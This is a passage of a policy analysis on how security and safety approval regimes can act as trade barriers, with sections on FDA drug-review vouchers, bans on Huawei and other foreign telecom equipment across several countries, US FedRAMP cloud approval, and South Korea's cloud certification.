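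National regulators still decide which medicines may be sold in their countries. Under a procedure that began in 2012, the WHO shares its assessment reports with them, and they aim to decide within 90 days. Meeting the standard remains expensive for new makers, and African companies have few medicines on the list. A separate, easier standard for these companies would give some patients medicines with less assurance of quality, so helping the companies upgrade their factories is a better remedy.

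### Faster US review for drugs made at home

In 2025 the FDA began prioritizing some drug reviews to encourage domestic manufacturing. Its first scheme, a pilot of "national priority vouchers" announced in June, aims to cut a drug's review to one or two months. To qualify, a drug must serve at least one of five priorities, which include addressing a public health crisis, meeting a large unmet medical need, lowering prices, and "onshoring", or moving development and manufacturing to the United States. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* describes the first approval under the pilot, in December 2025, as strengthening domestic antibiotic manufacturing.

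The FDA kept its ordinary standards of safety and effectiveness, so the voucher only makes approval faster. For a drug that will earn $50 million a month, approval eight months earlier brings in an extra $400 million. Foreign companies can qualify too, and the Danish firm Novo Nordisk won early approval for a stronger dose of its weight-loss drug.

Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's new-drugs office, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *DIA*). Industry groups asked the FDA to be more transparent and to explain how it planned to make the pilot permanent (RAPS, *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*). Critics also suspected favouritism towards companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as lower prices.

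The pilot's future is uncertain. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, but has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the programme. The health department says that the programme continues and that officials are reviewing comments from a June hearing.

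The scheme for generics depends entirely on location. The FDA (2025) announced in October 2025 that it would give priority to a generic if its maker met three conditions:

1. It tested bioequivalence in the United States, or did not need to test it.
2. It makes the finished product in the United States.
3. It buys the active ingredient only from US suppliers.

An eligible application may get an earlier target date for a decision, but Snow notes in *New FDA Program Prioritizes Review of Certain ANDAs* that the FDA won't shorten a target it has already set. The FDA (2026) still listed the program among its current measures in July.

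The FDA defends the scheme as protection against shortages. Only 9 percent of the makers of active ingredients for the US market are in the United States, compared with 44 percent in India and 22 percent in China. India did restrict exports of 26 drugs and ingredients in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. But domestic factories can fail too. In 2024 a hurricane flooded a North Carolina plant that made about 60 percent of the country's intravenous fluids, and the FDA allowed emergency imports to fill the gap. Several suppliers in different countries may be safer than one at home, yet the scheme treats an ingredient from Ireland the same as one from China.

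The testing condition is the hardest of the three to justify. A country at risk of losing its drug supply needs factories and ingredients, but where volunteers once gave blood samples doesn't matter during a shortage. The FDA points out that inspecting foreign test sites takes longer and costs more, but it could recover the extra cost through fees, which trade rules permit, without moving applications that rely on foreign tests down the queue. The scheme also covers generics that are in no danger of running short, even though the FDA already had a policy of prioritizing drugs in shortage.

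The scheme is also hard to reconcile with the TBT agreement's rule against making imports wait longer for review than domestic products. The United States could defend it on security grounds, but a complainant could instead propose purchase contracts, stockpiles or subsidies for drugs with vulnerable supplies, none of which would change the order of safety reviews.

A third measure, PreCheck, gives companies early FDA advice while they build new US factories. The FDA (2026) chose seven participants in June and named American global competitiveness as one of its aims, alongside a more resilient supply. Two of the seven, Fujifilm Biotechnologies and Kyowa Kirin, belong to Japanese groups. Foreign companies can join these schemes if they move production to the United States, because the FDA judges companies by where they make their drugs, not by who owns the company.

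## Judging the supplier instead of the product: telecom equipment

In telecom equipment, a company can be barred from selling altogether because of who owns it, which is not the case under the FDA's domestic-production schemes. Several governments have barred Huawei, the Chinese firm that leads the world market for mobile network equipment, although none has published proof that it deliberately built a weakness into its products. They treat it as a high-risk supplier because the Chinese state could give it orders.

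### Why a clean test proves less

A laboratory that tests a carbon monoxide alarm learns how that model will behave for years. But a mobile base station, the computer that connects phones to the network, stays in service for about ten years and receives new software throughout, so a test covers only the software installed at the time. The maker's engineers may also log in remotely to repair faults.

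Attackers have used software updates before. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update from the US software company SolarWinds without the company's knowledge, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Such an attack would be easier, and harder to detect, if the supplier cooperated.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Huawei says it has never received an order to spy and would refuse one. Outsiders can't check whether it has received such an order, and few Chinese firms could openly defy their government. In 2018, without naming Huawei, Australia banned suppliers from its fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks if they were likely to receive orders from a foreign government that conflicted with Australian law.

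There are good arguments against judging the supplier instead of the product. A firm that fails a product test can redesign the product, but it can't change its home country. Officials who don't have to show a fault can also exclude a competitor on a pretext. In *Surprise* (2022), the US technology blog Techdirt complains that American politicians have never proved their spying accusations against Huawei.

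Other states interfere with equipment too. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, US National Security Agency staff intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and planted surveillance tools in it. China is similarly suspicious of European equipment. *Secure and controllable*, an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations think tank, describes a June 2025 tender in which a Chinese state-owned utility sought new control systems for 67 wind turbines. The turbines were neither broken nor outdated, but the utility wanted to replace their controllers because they came from Europe.

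### The British centre that read Huawei's code

For ten years Britain relied on inspections of Huawei's equipment instead of a ban. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, where Huawei employees with British security clearance searched the company's source code for weaknesses. From 2014 an oversight board, chaired by a senior British cyber security official, supervised the centre and published reports on its work.

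Reading source code helps only if the same code runs in the network. A compiler turns source code into the machine instructions that equipment runs. The centre wanted to compile Huawei's code itself and compare the result with the software that British operators had installed. For years it could not do this reliably, because Huawei's process for building software was too disorderly to reproduce. The centre therefore couldn't be sure that it had read the code the operators were running.

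The code it did read was poor. In 2019 the board reported that one product had contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, and that some were years out of date. When somebody finds a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers have to find and fix every copy. Huawei had cut the number to six in a later version, but the board saw no material progress on the wider problems and could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risk. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements, but the board said it had seen nothing yet to give it confidence that Huawei would succeed.

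British officials did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. But a state that wanted access could exploit an accidental flaw, and a planted flaw would look like any other. The centre could measure the quality of the code, but it could not determine what anyone intended to do with it.

In January 2020 the British government still thought it could contain the risk. It kept high-risk suppliers out of the core, the central computers that identify subscribers and direct traffic, and limited them to 35 percent of the rest of a 5G network. In July it reversed course, banning operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and requiring them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

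The British government's stated reason was a US decision in May 2020 to bar chip factories that use American technology from making Huawei's chips without a licence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to switch to unfamiliar chips, whose security it could not vouch for. Politics also played a part. US officials had pressed for a ban, and 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over Huawei in March. The government estimated that its restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

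Protectionist intent is unlikely, since Britain had no large equipment maker of its own to protect and the main winners were Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. The problem with the chips justifies the ban on new purchases, but the order to remove installed equipment is harder to defend because that equipment contained the older chips. The best argument for removal is that old equipment still needs updates, which would come from a supplier that Britain no longer trusted and the United States was trying to cripple.

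### The US Covered List and its bill

Almost every electronic device sold in the United States needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecoms. Under a law signed in 2020, the FCC also keeps the Covered List, an exclusion list of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC must add an entry when Congress, the Commerce Department, a national security agency or a group of agencies finds such a risk, and it can't add one based on its own assessment.

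The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) gives the date of each entry on the list. The first five firms, added in March 2021, were the Chinese companies Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The entries for the last three covered only uses such as public safety and critical infrastructure surveillance. Until December 2025, every firm the FCC named on the list was Chinese or Russian.

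The list at first only stopped operators from spending federal subsidies on the firms' equipment. In November 2022, after a public consultation, the FCC also stopped authorising new equipment. It banned new Huawei and ZTE equipment outright, but only froze the other three firms' applications until they documented their safeguards. In *The FCC Got the Router Ban Wrong*, Wallsten (2026), who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, thinks the consultation made the rules more precise, as this distinction shows, and helped them survive legal challenge.

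Congress set aside $1.9 billion to pay small operators, many of them rural, to remove their Huawei and ZTE equipment. According to Techdirt, the estimated cost jumped from $1.8 billion to $5.6 billion in 2022. The FCC later cut the estimate to $4.98 billion, so the fund covered less than two-fifths of the cost. Congress authorised a loan for the remaining $3.08 billion in December 2024. The FCC raised about $3.5 billion by auctioning radio frequencies in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B*) and repaid the Treasury in September (Krishnan, 2026, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*).

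*House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August 2026 that congressional investigators had found Chinese telecom firms still present in US networks despite the funding. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a think tank that favours stricter rules, counts thousands of authorised devices still in use that contain the listed firms' components. Lists of named firms have a practical weakness, because a barred company can still sell parts to companies that are not barred.

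The FCC has begun to close that gap. Since 13 October 2026 it has refused devices containing a listed firm's logic-bearing components, such as processors, if that firm could not have sold the whole product itself. This applies wherever the device was made. A week later the FCC blocked two products because they contained chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the US law firm Wiley Rein.

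### From named firms to everything made abroad

In December 2025 the FCC's list expanded from particular companies' products to a whole class of foreign-made products. Congress had given security agencies a year to review DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, and required the FCC to list DJI if they didn't. On 21 December a group of agencies convened by the White House instead found that all foreign-made drones and critical drone components posed an unacceptable risk. The FCC listed them the next day and has since added three more classes of product.

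| Date | Foreign-made products added | Later exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drones and their critical components | Drones that the defence department had cleared, until January 2027; toy drones |
| March 2026 | Consumer routers | Models that receive individual approval |
| July 2026 | Power inverters with remote connections, used for example with solar panels | Some that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit; models that receive individual approval |
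| July 2026 | Mobile robots over 4.4 pounds, including some robot vacuum cleaners | Models that receive individual approval |

The new entries cover only new models. Shops may keep selling models the FCC had already authorised, and owners may keep using them.

An inverter or robot counts as "foreign-produced" if it fails the Buy American test for government purchases. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains that a product must generally be made in the United States, with domestic parts accounting for more than 65 percent of the cost of its components. If a US company builds a custom warehouse robot in Ohio from $6,000 of American parts and $4,000 of Japanese ones, the robot counts as foreign. For standard off-the-shelf products, officials generally waive the 65 percent requirement but still look at where the product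 was made.

The definition for routers is wider. It covers any major stage of production abroad, including design, and the agencies applied it "regardless of the nationality of the producer" (FCC 2026). Wallsten points out that almost no consumer routers are made in the United States, apart from some that SpaceX says it makes in Texas for its Starlink service. American brands such as Netgear and Google make theirs overseas.

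A producer can ask the defence department or the Department of Homeland Security for a "conditional approval", which for routers lasts up to 18 months. For robots, only the defence department can grant one. The Covered List began as an exclusion list, but it now works as an approval list for foreign production because every foreign-made model in these classes needs a conditional approval.

Applicants must provide information about their owners, directors, foreign government influence, the origin of every component and who controls software updates, all of which bears on security. But they must also submit a dated plan to set up or expand manufacturing in the United States and report on its progress every quarter. Broadband Breakfast, a US trade publication, reported that router companies thought a move to domestic production unlikely in the short term.

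The government gives two reasons for these entries, and the manufacturing plan fits only the second. The first is that attackers could use the devices to spy or to cause damage. A factory in Texas would make tampering during assembly harder, but it would not fix badly written router software. The second is that the country should not depend on foreign production. According to the drone finding, drones "must be produced in the United States" and the domestic industry had to be "resilient and independent". This is an aim of industrial policy, even if a government can have military reasons for it.

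The drone exceptions show which aim prevails when the two conflict. The defence department judged that certain drones it had cleared posed no security risk, and the FCC took them off the list within weeks. But that exemption ends on 1 January 2027, and there would be no reason for an end date if the drones' security were the only concern.

*Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, calls the list a tool of "security-driven industrial policy" and describes it as "brutally fast" and hard to undo in court. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has defended the additions (Neenan, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*, October 2026). Supporters include the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, which wrote to the FCC in March to oppose a petition against the expansion and cited the dangers of drones from DJI and Autel (*Protecting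 against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*, 2026). Its case is about two firms, but the rule it defends covers every foreign maker. *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (2026), from the technology industry's Disruptive Competition Project, warns of harm to supply chains, consumers and innovation.

### India's trusted sources

India pursued similar goals in a different way. After a deadly border clash with China in June 2020, its cabinet approved a security directive for the telecom sector that December. Since 15 June 2021, operators may connect new equipment to their networks only if it comes from a "trusted source". They apply through an online portal, naming the supplier and the product. The National Cyber Security Coordinator decides, with the approval of a committee that is led by the deputy national security adviser and includes two members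 from industry and an independent expert. Operators may keep the equipment they already have.

The portal lists approved suppliers and products, and the same directive gives preference to local goods. A trusted source that also meets the conditions of India's Preferential Market Access scheme, which favours domestically made products, is labelled an "Indian trusted source". The committee's tasks include increasing the use of equipment from these suppliers.

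A foreign supplier such as Nokia can therefore pass the security check without meeting the local preference, and the preference is a separate advantage for its rivals. This is more transparent than the US exemption, where a foreign maker must promise local production to pass the security check. Critics of the Indian preference can argue about its size without arguing about espionage. But the committee that decides whom to trust must also promote local suppliers, and it could serve both aims by being slow or demanding with foreign applicants. Moving the preference to the industry ministry would remove that temptation with little loss of security.

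### Europe's argument over naming countries

In January 2020 the EU agreed on a 5G "toolbox", which recommended that member states assess how risky each supplier was, restrict high-risk suppliers, and keep them out of the most sensitive parts of their networks, such as the core. Fortune (2020) quoted Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, as saying that the tools would help build infrastructure "with the highest security standards". It also reported that the EU was preparing to raise the price of bids from companies based in countries with protectionist procurement laws, such as China. Raising bid prices was a trade measure, and Chinese officials had reason to see it as connected to the toolbox.

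The toolbox was not binding, and governments used it unevenly. By June 2023 only ten member states had restricted or excluded high-risk suppliers. German operators relied heavily on Huawei. In 2024 they agreed with the government to remove Huawei and ZTE parts from their 5G cores by the end of 2026, and to replace the two firms' management software in the rest of their networks by the end of 2029.

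On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act with binding rules on high-risk suppliers. The Commission could designate a country as a source of cyber risk, and suppliers with ties to that country could then count as high-risk. The rules would cover 18 critical sectors, including energy and transport. The Commission or at least three member states could request a joint risk assessment. Once the list of high-risk suppliers was published, mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. The proposal named no country or company, but Agence Europe's *Revision of Cybersecurity Act already drawing criticism from China and Huawei* noted that China had been the main suspect for years.

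China's foreign ministry replied that the plan had no factual basis and politicised cybersecurity, according to MLex's *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers* (2026). On 4 June China objected at the WTO's Council for Trade in Services, where members discuss each other's policies. According to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, China called the draft's "non-technical risks" arbitrary, said the rules would exclude firms by country whatever they sold, and described them as disguised industrial protection that violated GATS, the agreement on services. Raising a complaint at a meeting doesn't start a formal dispute, so no panel will rule on it unless China brings a case, presumably after the EU adopts the law.

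China's complaint has some merit. A firm cannot overcome a designation of its home country by improving its product, and two of Huawei's main rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, are based in the EU. The EU would probably rely on the security exception, under which it would not have to compare its rules with milder ones. In July a spokesperson for China's main trade promotion body asked the EU for "technology neutrality" and performance-oriented rules. That is a fair standard, though the buyer that replaced European wind-turbine controllers did not apply it.

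European operators objected to the cost. In September, 17 telecom executives, including the heads of Orange, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica, signed a letter from the lobby group Connect Europe estimating that replacing equipment would cost up to 40 billion euros. They said the money would have to come out of investment in fibre, 5G and 6G. Global Times' *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026) reported the letter and a Chinese foreign ministry claim that the law could cost the EU more than 360 billion euros over five years.

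Both figures come from parties that want to stop the law. The operators' figure may also include old equipment they would have to replace anyway. If equipment lasts ten years and its ages are spread evenly, 30 percent of it would wear out in the 36 months before the deadline. The other 70 percent would lose an average of three and a half years of use, or 35 percent of its life. The rule would then destroy about 25 percent of the equipment's value when new (0.7 × 0.35). If the 40 billion euros is the full price of new equipment, the extra cost of the rule is closer to 10 billion, plus the expense of doing the work in a hurry. A longer deadline would reduce the extra cost but leave the suspect equipment in place for longer.

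At the end of November, Politico reported that the member states had dropped the plan to designate countries because they feared China would retaliate against their trade. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine* (2026) stressed that Huawei could still face restrictions. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) reported that regulators would now judge individual companies and could still ban or remove dangerous equipment. China's chamber of commerce in Brussels welcomed the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that the EU would lose geopolitical influence if it did not name its adversaries. The Parliament also has to agree to the final law.

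The member states reportedly made this change out of fear, but it may improve the law. A regulator judging a company needs evidence about it, such as its ownership, dependence on state finance or record of fixing flaws, and the company can contest that evidence. But if officials in practice treat a Chinese address as sufficient, the new wording will change little except that they won't have to state that reason openly.

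### Is nationality a fair proxy for risk?

A supplier's nationality is a reasonable guide to the risk that a hostile state will order the supplier to misuse its access. Inspecting the product cannot rule this out, as the Banbury centre found, and the likelihood depends on the state. But this reasoning supports suspicion of only a few countries, and nationality is no guide to careless engineering.

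Most of the attacks that the US government cited to justify its router ban exploited carelessness. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, mainly used Cisco and Netgear routers. Wallsten notes that American companies designed these routers and left them vulnerable by ending security updates for old models. Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, got into US telecom operators through Cisco equipment, and Cisco's researchers reported that most of the intrusions they reviewed involved stolen passwords or other credentials. The routers' country of manufacture had little to do with either attack.

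The criterion for a ban can greatly affect how many safe products buyers can choose from, as a hypothetical market shows. Suppose shops sell 100 models of router. A hostile state could command the makers of 10, another 85 come from other foreign factories, and 5 are made at home. Suppose also that 40 percent of each group will stop receiving updates within two years. A ban on all foreign-made routers leaves 5 models, of which 2 will soon be unsafe, so buyers have 3 good ones. A ban on the 10 suspect models, combined with a rule that every maker must supply updates for longer, removes those 10 and at most 36 others, leaving at least 54 good ones. If some makers extend their updates to comply, more models stay on sale.

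Defenders of the wider ban can reply that the government will not find all 10 suspect makers, because firms change names, license their designs or sell through intermediaries. The HiSilicon chips show that this happens with components. Where a product is made also matters in itself, because a state can tamper with goods in any factory on its territory, whoever owns it. That would justify restrictions on factories in particular countries, but the US rule also burdens makers in every other country, treating a router from Finland the same as one from China. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that the wording is neutral between countries, though most people understand it to target China.

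The approaches that governments have tried or proposed differ mainly in which risks they cover and how many harmless suppliers they shut out.

| Approach | Example | Handles well | Main gap | Burden on harmless foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security duties for all suppliers or operators | Britain's 2021 telecom security law; Wallsten's proposal for router makers | Poor engineering, missing updates, stolen passwords | A supplier that obeys a hostile state | Low, and the same for domestic firms |
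| Limits in the core network | Britain, January 2020; Germany, 2024 | Theft of subscriber data, control of traffic | Sabotage of many base stations at once | Low |
| Bans on named firms | Britain, July 2020; US list from 2021 | Misuse by a state-directed supplier | Components and rebranded products | Low if the evidence is sound |
| Bans on all foreign production | US list since December 2025 | Dependence on foreign factories, tampering abroad | Poor engineering at home, devices already installed | High |

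Allies disagree on the technical question of whether limits in the core are enough. Australian officials argued in 2018 that the distinction between the core and the rest of the network would break down in 5G, because operators would move sensitive computing closer to the antennas. British officials thought operators could keep the two apart, and the government acted on that view in January 2020. The British position depends on each network being built as planned, and a supplier with many base stations could still switch them off. The 35 percent cap addressed that second problem by limiting how much of the network one supplier could disable.

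Security duties that apply to everyone are the natural starting point, because they address the weaknesses attackers have actually used and don't favor domestic firms. A ban on buying new network equipment from suppliers that a hostile state can command is also defensible, as long as the government names the firms and has evidence about who controls them. Forcing owners to remove equipment they already have needs a stronger case, because it costs far more and they can often wait until the equipment wears out.

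The US bans on whole classes of foreign-made goods fail the excess-cost test as security measures. Universal security duties combined with bans on named firms would do more against the attacks the government cited and would leave most foreign makers in the market. The class-wide bans are easier to explain as measures against dependence on foreign suppliers, but, as with medicines, several suppliers in allied countries may be safer than domestic production alone.

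## The cost of getting on the list: cloud services

The US rules on routers and drones openly exclude foreign producers. The government's approval list for cloud services mostly ignores nationality, but joining it can cost a provider millions of dollars and take years. Cloud services let customers rent computing power, storage or software over the internet. In 2011 the White House budget office created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to vet the services that federal agencies use. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs it. Each agency used to vet services for itself, but one FedRAMP review is now supposed to serve them all.

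### How a service gets approved

Nearly all the services now on the list took the traditional route, which usually has five steps. *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes this route.

1. The provider adapts its service to a baseline, the set of security controls for the harm that a breach could cause. The moderate baseline has 323 controls, covering matters such as passwords, encryption and backups. About three-quarters of the authorisations that major agencies were using in April 2023 were at this level.
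2. The provider finds a federal agency that wants the service and agrees to sponsor it.
3. The provider hires and pays an accredited third-party assessor, which tests the controls and reports any weaknesses.
4. The sponsor reviews the results, accepts the remaining risk and authorises the service for its own use. FedRAMP's staff then review the documents and mark the service as approved on a public website.
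5. The provider keeps scanning for weaknesses, reports to its government customers and undergoes regular reassessment.

GAO asked 13 providers what they had spent on approvals between 2020 and 2022. Eight gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. The estimates are hard to compare because one provider that reported $367,000 had counted only its assessor, while a small business that reported $3 million had also counted staff, contractors and changes to its systems. Two providers had to change their encryption to meet the FIPS 140 standard. As with the medical monitor, such costs are hardest on small sellers.

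It will be hard to tell whether approval has become cheaper since then. FedRAMP (2026) announced in February that it would not collect or publish the prices of cloud services, assessors or advisers.

### The sponsor bottleneck

Sponsoring a service costs an agency money and benefits every other agency that later uses it. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated that it spent about $380,000 on each of the 27 services it sponsored. Suppose ten agencies would each gain $100,000 from using a new service. Together they would gain $1 million, more than twice what sponsoring it would cost at that rate, but no single agency would gain enough to cover the cost, so each waits for another to sponsor it.

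Four of the providers GAO questioned, two of them small businesses, said sponsors were hard to find. Agencies told the providers they wanted the service but not the work of sponsoring it. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, complained in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that in late 2024 a new provider could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it could find a sponsor. Just over 350 services had completed it in 13 years. FedRAMP's managers had a reason to make the process look bad, since they were presenting their own reforms, but GAO heard about the same problems in its interviews.

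### From guidance to statute

The White House memo that created FedRAMP in December 2011 required agencies to use only cloud services that met FedRAMP's requirements. It did not bind companies, and agencies didn't always comply. In late 2022, nine agencies reported that they were still using services FedRAMP had not approved.

Cloud providers that wanted federal customers needed FedRAMP approval in practice. The defence department extended the programme's reach to private companies by requiring that the cloud products its contractors used meet FedRAMP standards. Boeing's choice of cloud provider therefore depended partly on a programme designed for government offices.

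In December 2022 Congress wrote FedRAMP into law. The provisions, which cover its governing board and the role of its assessors, expire in December 2027 unless Congress renews them. In 2024 the White House budget office (OMB) replaced the 2011 instruction with its *FedRAMP Policy Memo*. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* page tells officials that the program's authority "may not be ignored".

Approval can also be required for bidding, which is a heavier burden than requiring it for use because a provider must pay for approval before it knows whether it will have a customer. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs told its staff in July not to state or imply in tenders that bidders needed existing approval. Instead, the winner submits its security documents after the award. This keeps the security requirement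 and lets firms without approval compete.

### What FedRAMP 20x changed

GSA announced a reform called FedRAMP 20x in March 2025 and opened it to all providers in the summer of 2026. Providers can now apply to FedRAMP without a sponsor, and they submit measurable evidence instead of long written descriptions. For example, a provider might supply data showing how many of its administrators log in with a second security check, rather than a written statement that they all do.

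The new rules sort approvals into four classes. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly correspond to the old low, moderate and high levels. In November 2026 the AI search company Perplexity became the first to receive full Class C approval under 20x, according to Will's (2026) *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. Seven services had Class A approvals, and nearly 100 more had begun the process. No service had full approval in Class B or D, though some had earlier pilot approvals in Classes B and C.

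FedRAMP listed 559 approved services in mid-November 2026, only 39 of them under 20x. Most of the recent growth therefore came through the old route, which FedRAMP sped up by putting nearly all its staff on the backlog. GSA (2025) counted 114 approvals in fiscal 2025 by July, more than double the number for all of fiscal 2024. By September 2025 FedRAMP had cut its final review from more than a year to under 30 days. In *Propelling Change* (2026), FedRAMP announced that it would stop accepting new applications through the old route in June 2027.

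FedRAMP says the old rules also effectively forced providers to build separate government versions of their products, which were more expensive and worse than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it approved in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was such a version. The reform is meant to let agencies buy the commercial products instead. That would also help foreign providers, who would no longer need to maintain a version for one government.

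Cheaper approval is an improvement only if the safety check survives, and some of the speed may have come from checking less. GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide for themselves. Many agencies lack the staff to do so. FedRAMP has about two dozen employees, or one for every 23 approved services, and former staff told the news organisation ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. Those former staff may resent the cuts that shrank the programme, and nobody has yet shown that recently approved services are less secure.

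### The review of Microsoft's GCC High

A March 2026 ProPublica account of one review shows how hard it is to refuse a supplier that customers already depend on. GCC High is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. The Justice Department authorised it in early 2020 after a third-party assessor examined it, and it reached FedRAMP for final review that April.

FedRAMP requires providers to encrypt data as it travels between servers. Its reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where GCC High did this, and suggested starting with the email service. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out the details. Reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams. Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, blamed FedRAMP for never setting a standard for such diagrams.

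Microsoft hired two assessors at different times, Coalfire and Kratos, and a former reviewer says both privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. GSA says paying assessors does not create an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors. But FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to put in their reports, which suggests that it did not fully trust the arrangement.

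In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the talks and told Microsoft to start again. By then other agencies and defence contractors had adopted GCC High. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with Microsoft. She had authorised GCC High, and her department could not easily replace it. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring was unrelated to her decisions.

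A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. His team got through only two of the many services in GCC High and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". The team still recommended approval, partly because refusal would affect agencies already using the product. FedRAMP approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to buyers about unknown risks. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions.

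If a start-up had left the same questions unanswered, FedRAMP could have refused it without disrupting any agency. Microsoft was harder to refuse because the rules let agencies install its product during the review, and each new user made refusal more disruptive. In Carpenter's model, regulators approve familiar firms faster because they know more about them. But FedRAMP's reviewers still knew little about GCC High after four years, so Microsoft's advantage came from agencies' dependence on its product rather than from trust. FedRAMP could have kept more of its power to refuse by limiting use to the sponsoring agency until the review ended.

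FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) forbids agencies to demand more security information from approved providers than FedRAMP does, unless the agency's head finds a demonstrable need. The rule spares providers from proving the same thing repeatedly, but it makes the quality of the first review more important, because any mistake carries over to every agency that shares the approval.

### Is FedRAMP neutral towards foreign providers?

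In *Oceans Apart* (2023), Kenneth Propp, a former US government lawyer, argues that FedRAMP judges providers on security, not nationality. He was writing against European plans for cloud certification and relied partly on material from US business groups. FedRAMP's list gives his claim some support, since services added in the autumn of 2026 include products from TeamViewer of Germany, M-Files of Finland and Thomson Reuters of Canada. But the running totals on FedRAMP's site don't break providers down by country, and a list of successful applicants can't show how many foreign firms gave up or never applied.

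Some conditions are harder for foreign providers to meet. FedRAMP restricts where providers may keep data at the high level, which covers areas such as law enforcement and health, but not at the low and moderate levels. Individual agencies can add their own conditions. The Justice Department allowed only US citizens to help run or maintain its systems, unless it granted a waiver. American providers must follow these rules too, but foreign ones are more likely to have their data centres and engineers abroad.

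The concern behind the citizenship rule was real. In 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers based in China to maintain US government systems, including GCC High. The written security plan that Microsoft gave the Justice Department did not mention them, although the company says it told officials in other ways. The rule did not keep these engineers out because officials did not know who was doing the work. Microsoft has since ended the practice.

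The sponsor requirement is harder to justify. A provider that already sells to the government knows officials it can ask to sponsor it, but a foreign newcomer may not. The requirement mainly determined which agency did the first review, and it did not make the service itself safer. In August 2026 FedRAMP opened a temporary path that lets some providers, including those that had lost a sponsor, seek approval under the old standards without one. If FedRAMP can do this review itself, the search for a sponsor was an excess cost, and therefore protectionist in effect, even though it also hurt small American firms.

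The law requires assessors to report any foreign interest, influence or control every year, and any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours. It does not ban foreign-owned assessors.

Since July, FedRAMP's website has no longer shown how often agencies reuse each approval, according to its list of changes (FedRAMP, 2026). This makes it harder for outsiders to see whether agencies mostly buy from a few large American firms.

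### South Korea's separate servers

South Korea's Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP) certifies cloud services for public bodies. It began in 2016, and a 2022 amendment gave it a statutory basis. Providers had to keep public bodies' data in Korea, use encryption validated by a Korean programme that favours local ciphers, and run the service on servers physically separate from those used by private customers.

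Physical separation was expensive for global providers, whose prices are low partly because many customers share the same machines, with software keeping them apart. No foreign provider had a CSAP certificate before 2023, when Korea divided the programme into low, medium and high tiers and accepted software separation in the low tier, which covers systems without sensitive data. Microsoft obtained a low-tier certificate in December 2024, and Google and Amazon followed in 2025.

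The US trade office lists CSAP as a trade barrier, and US cloud companies that want the contracts have supplied many of the complaints. Korean providers that had already paid for separate servers opposed the looser tier, which would expose them to more competition.

Separation has a security benefit, because researchers have found processor flaws that could let one customer read another's data on a shared machine. But a provider can prevent this by reserving individual machines for public bodies inside an ordinary data centre. Where that gives enough protection, requiring a wholly separate installation imposes excess cost. The data location and cipher requirements still apply in the low tier, so a foreign provider has to adapt its product for Korea.

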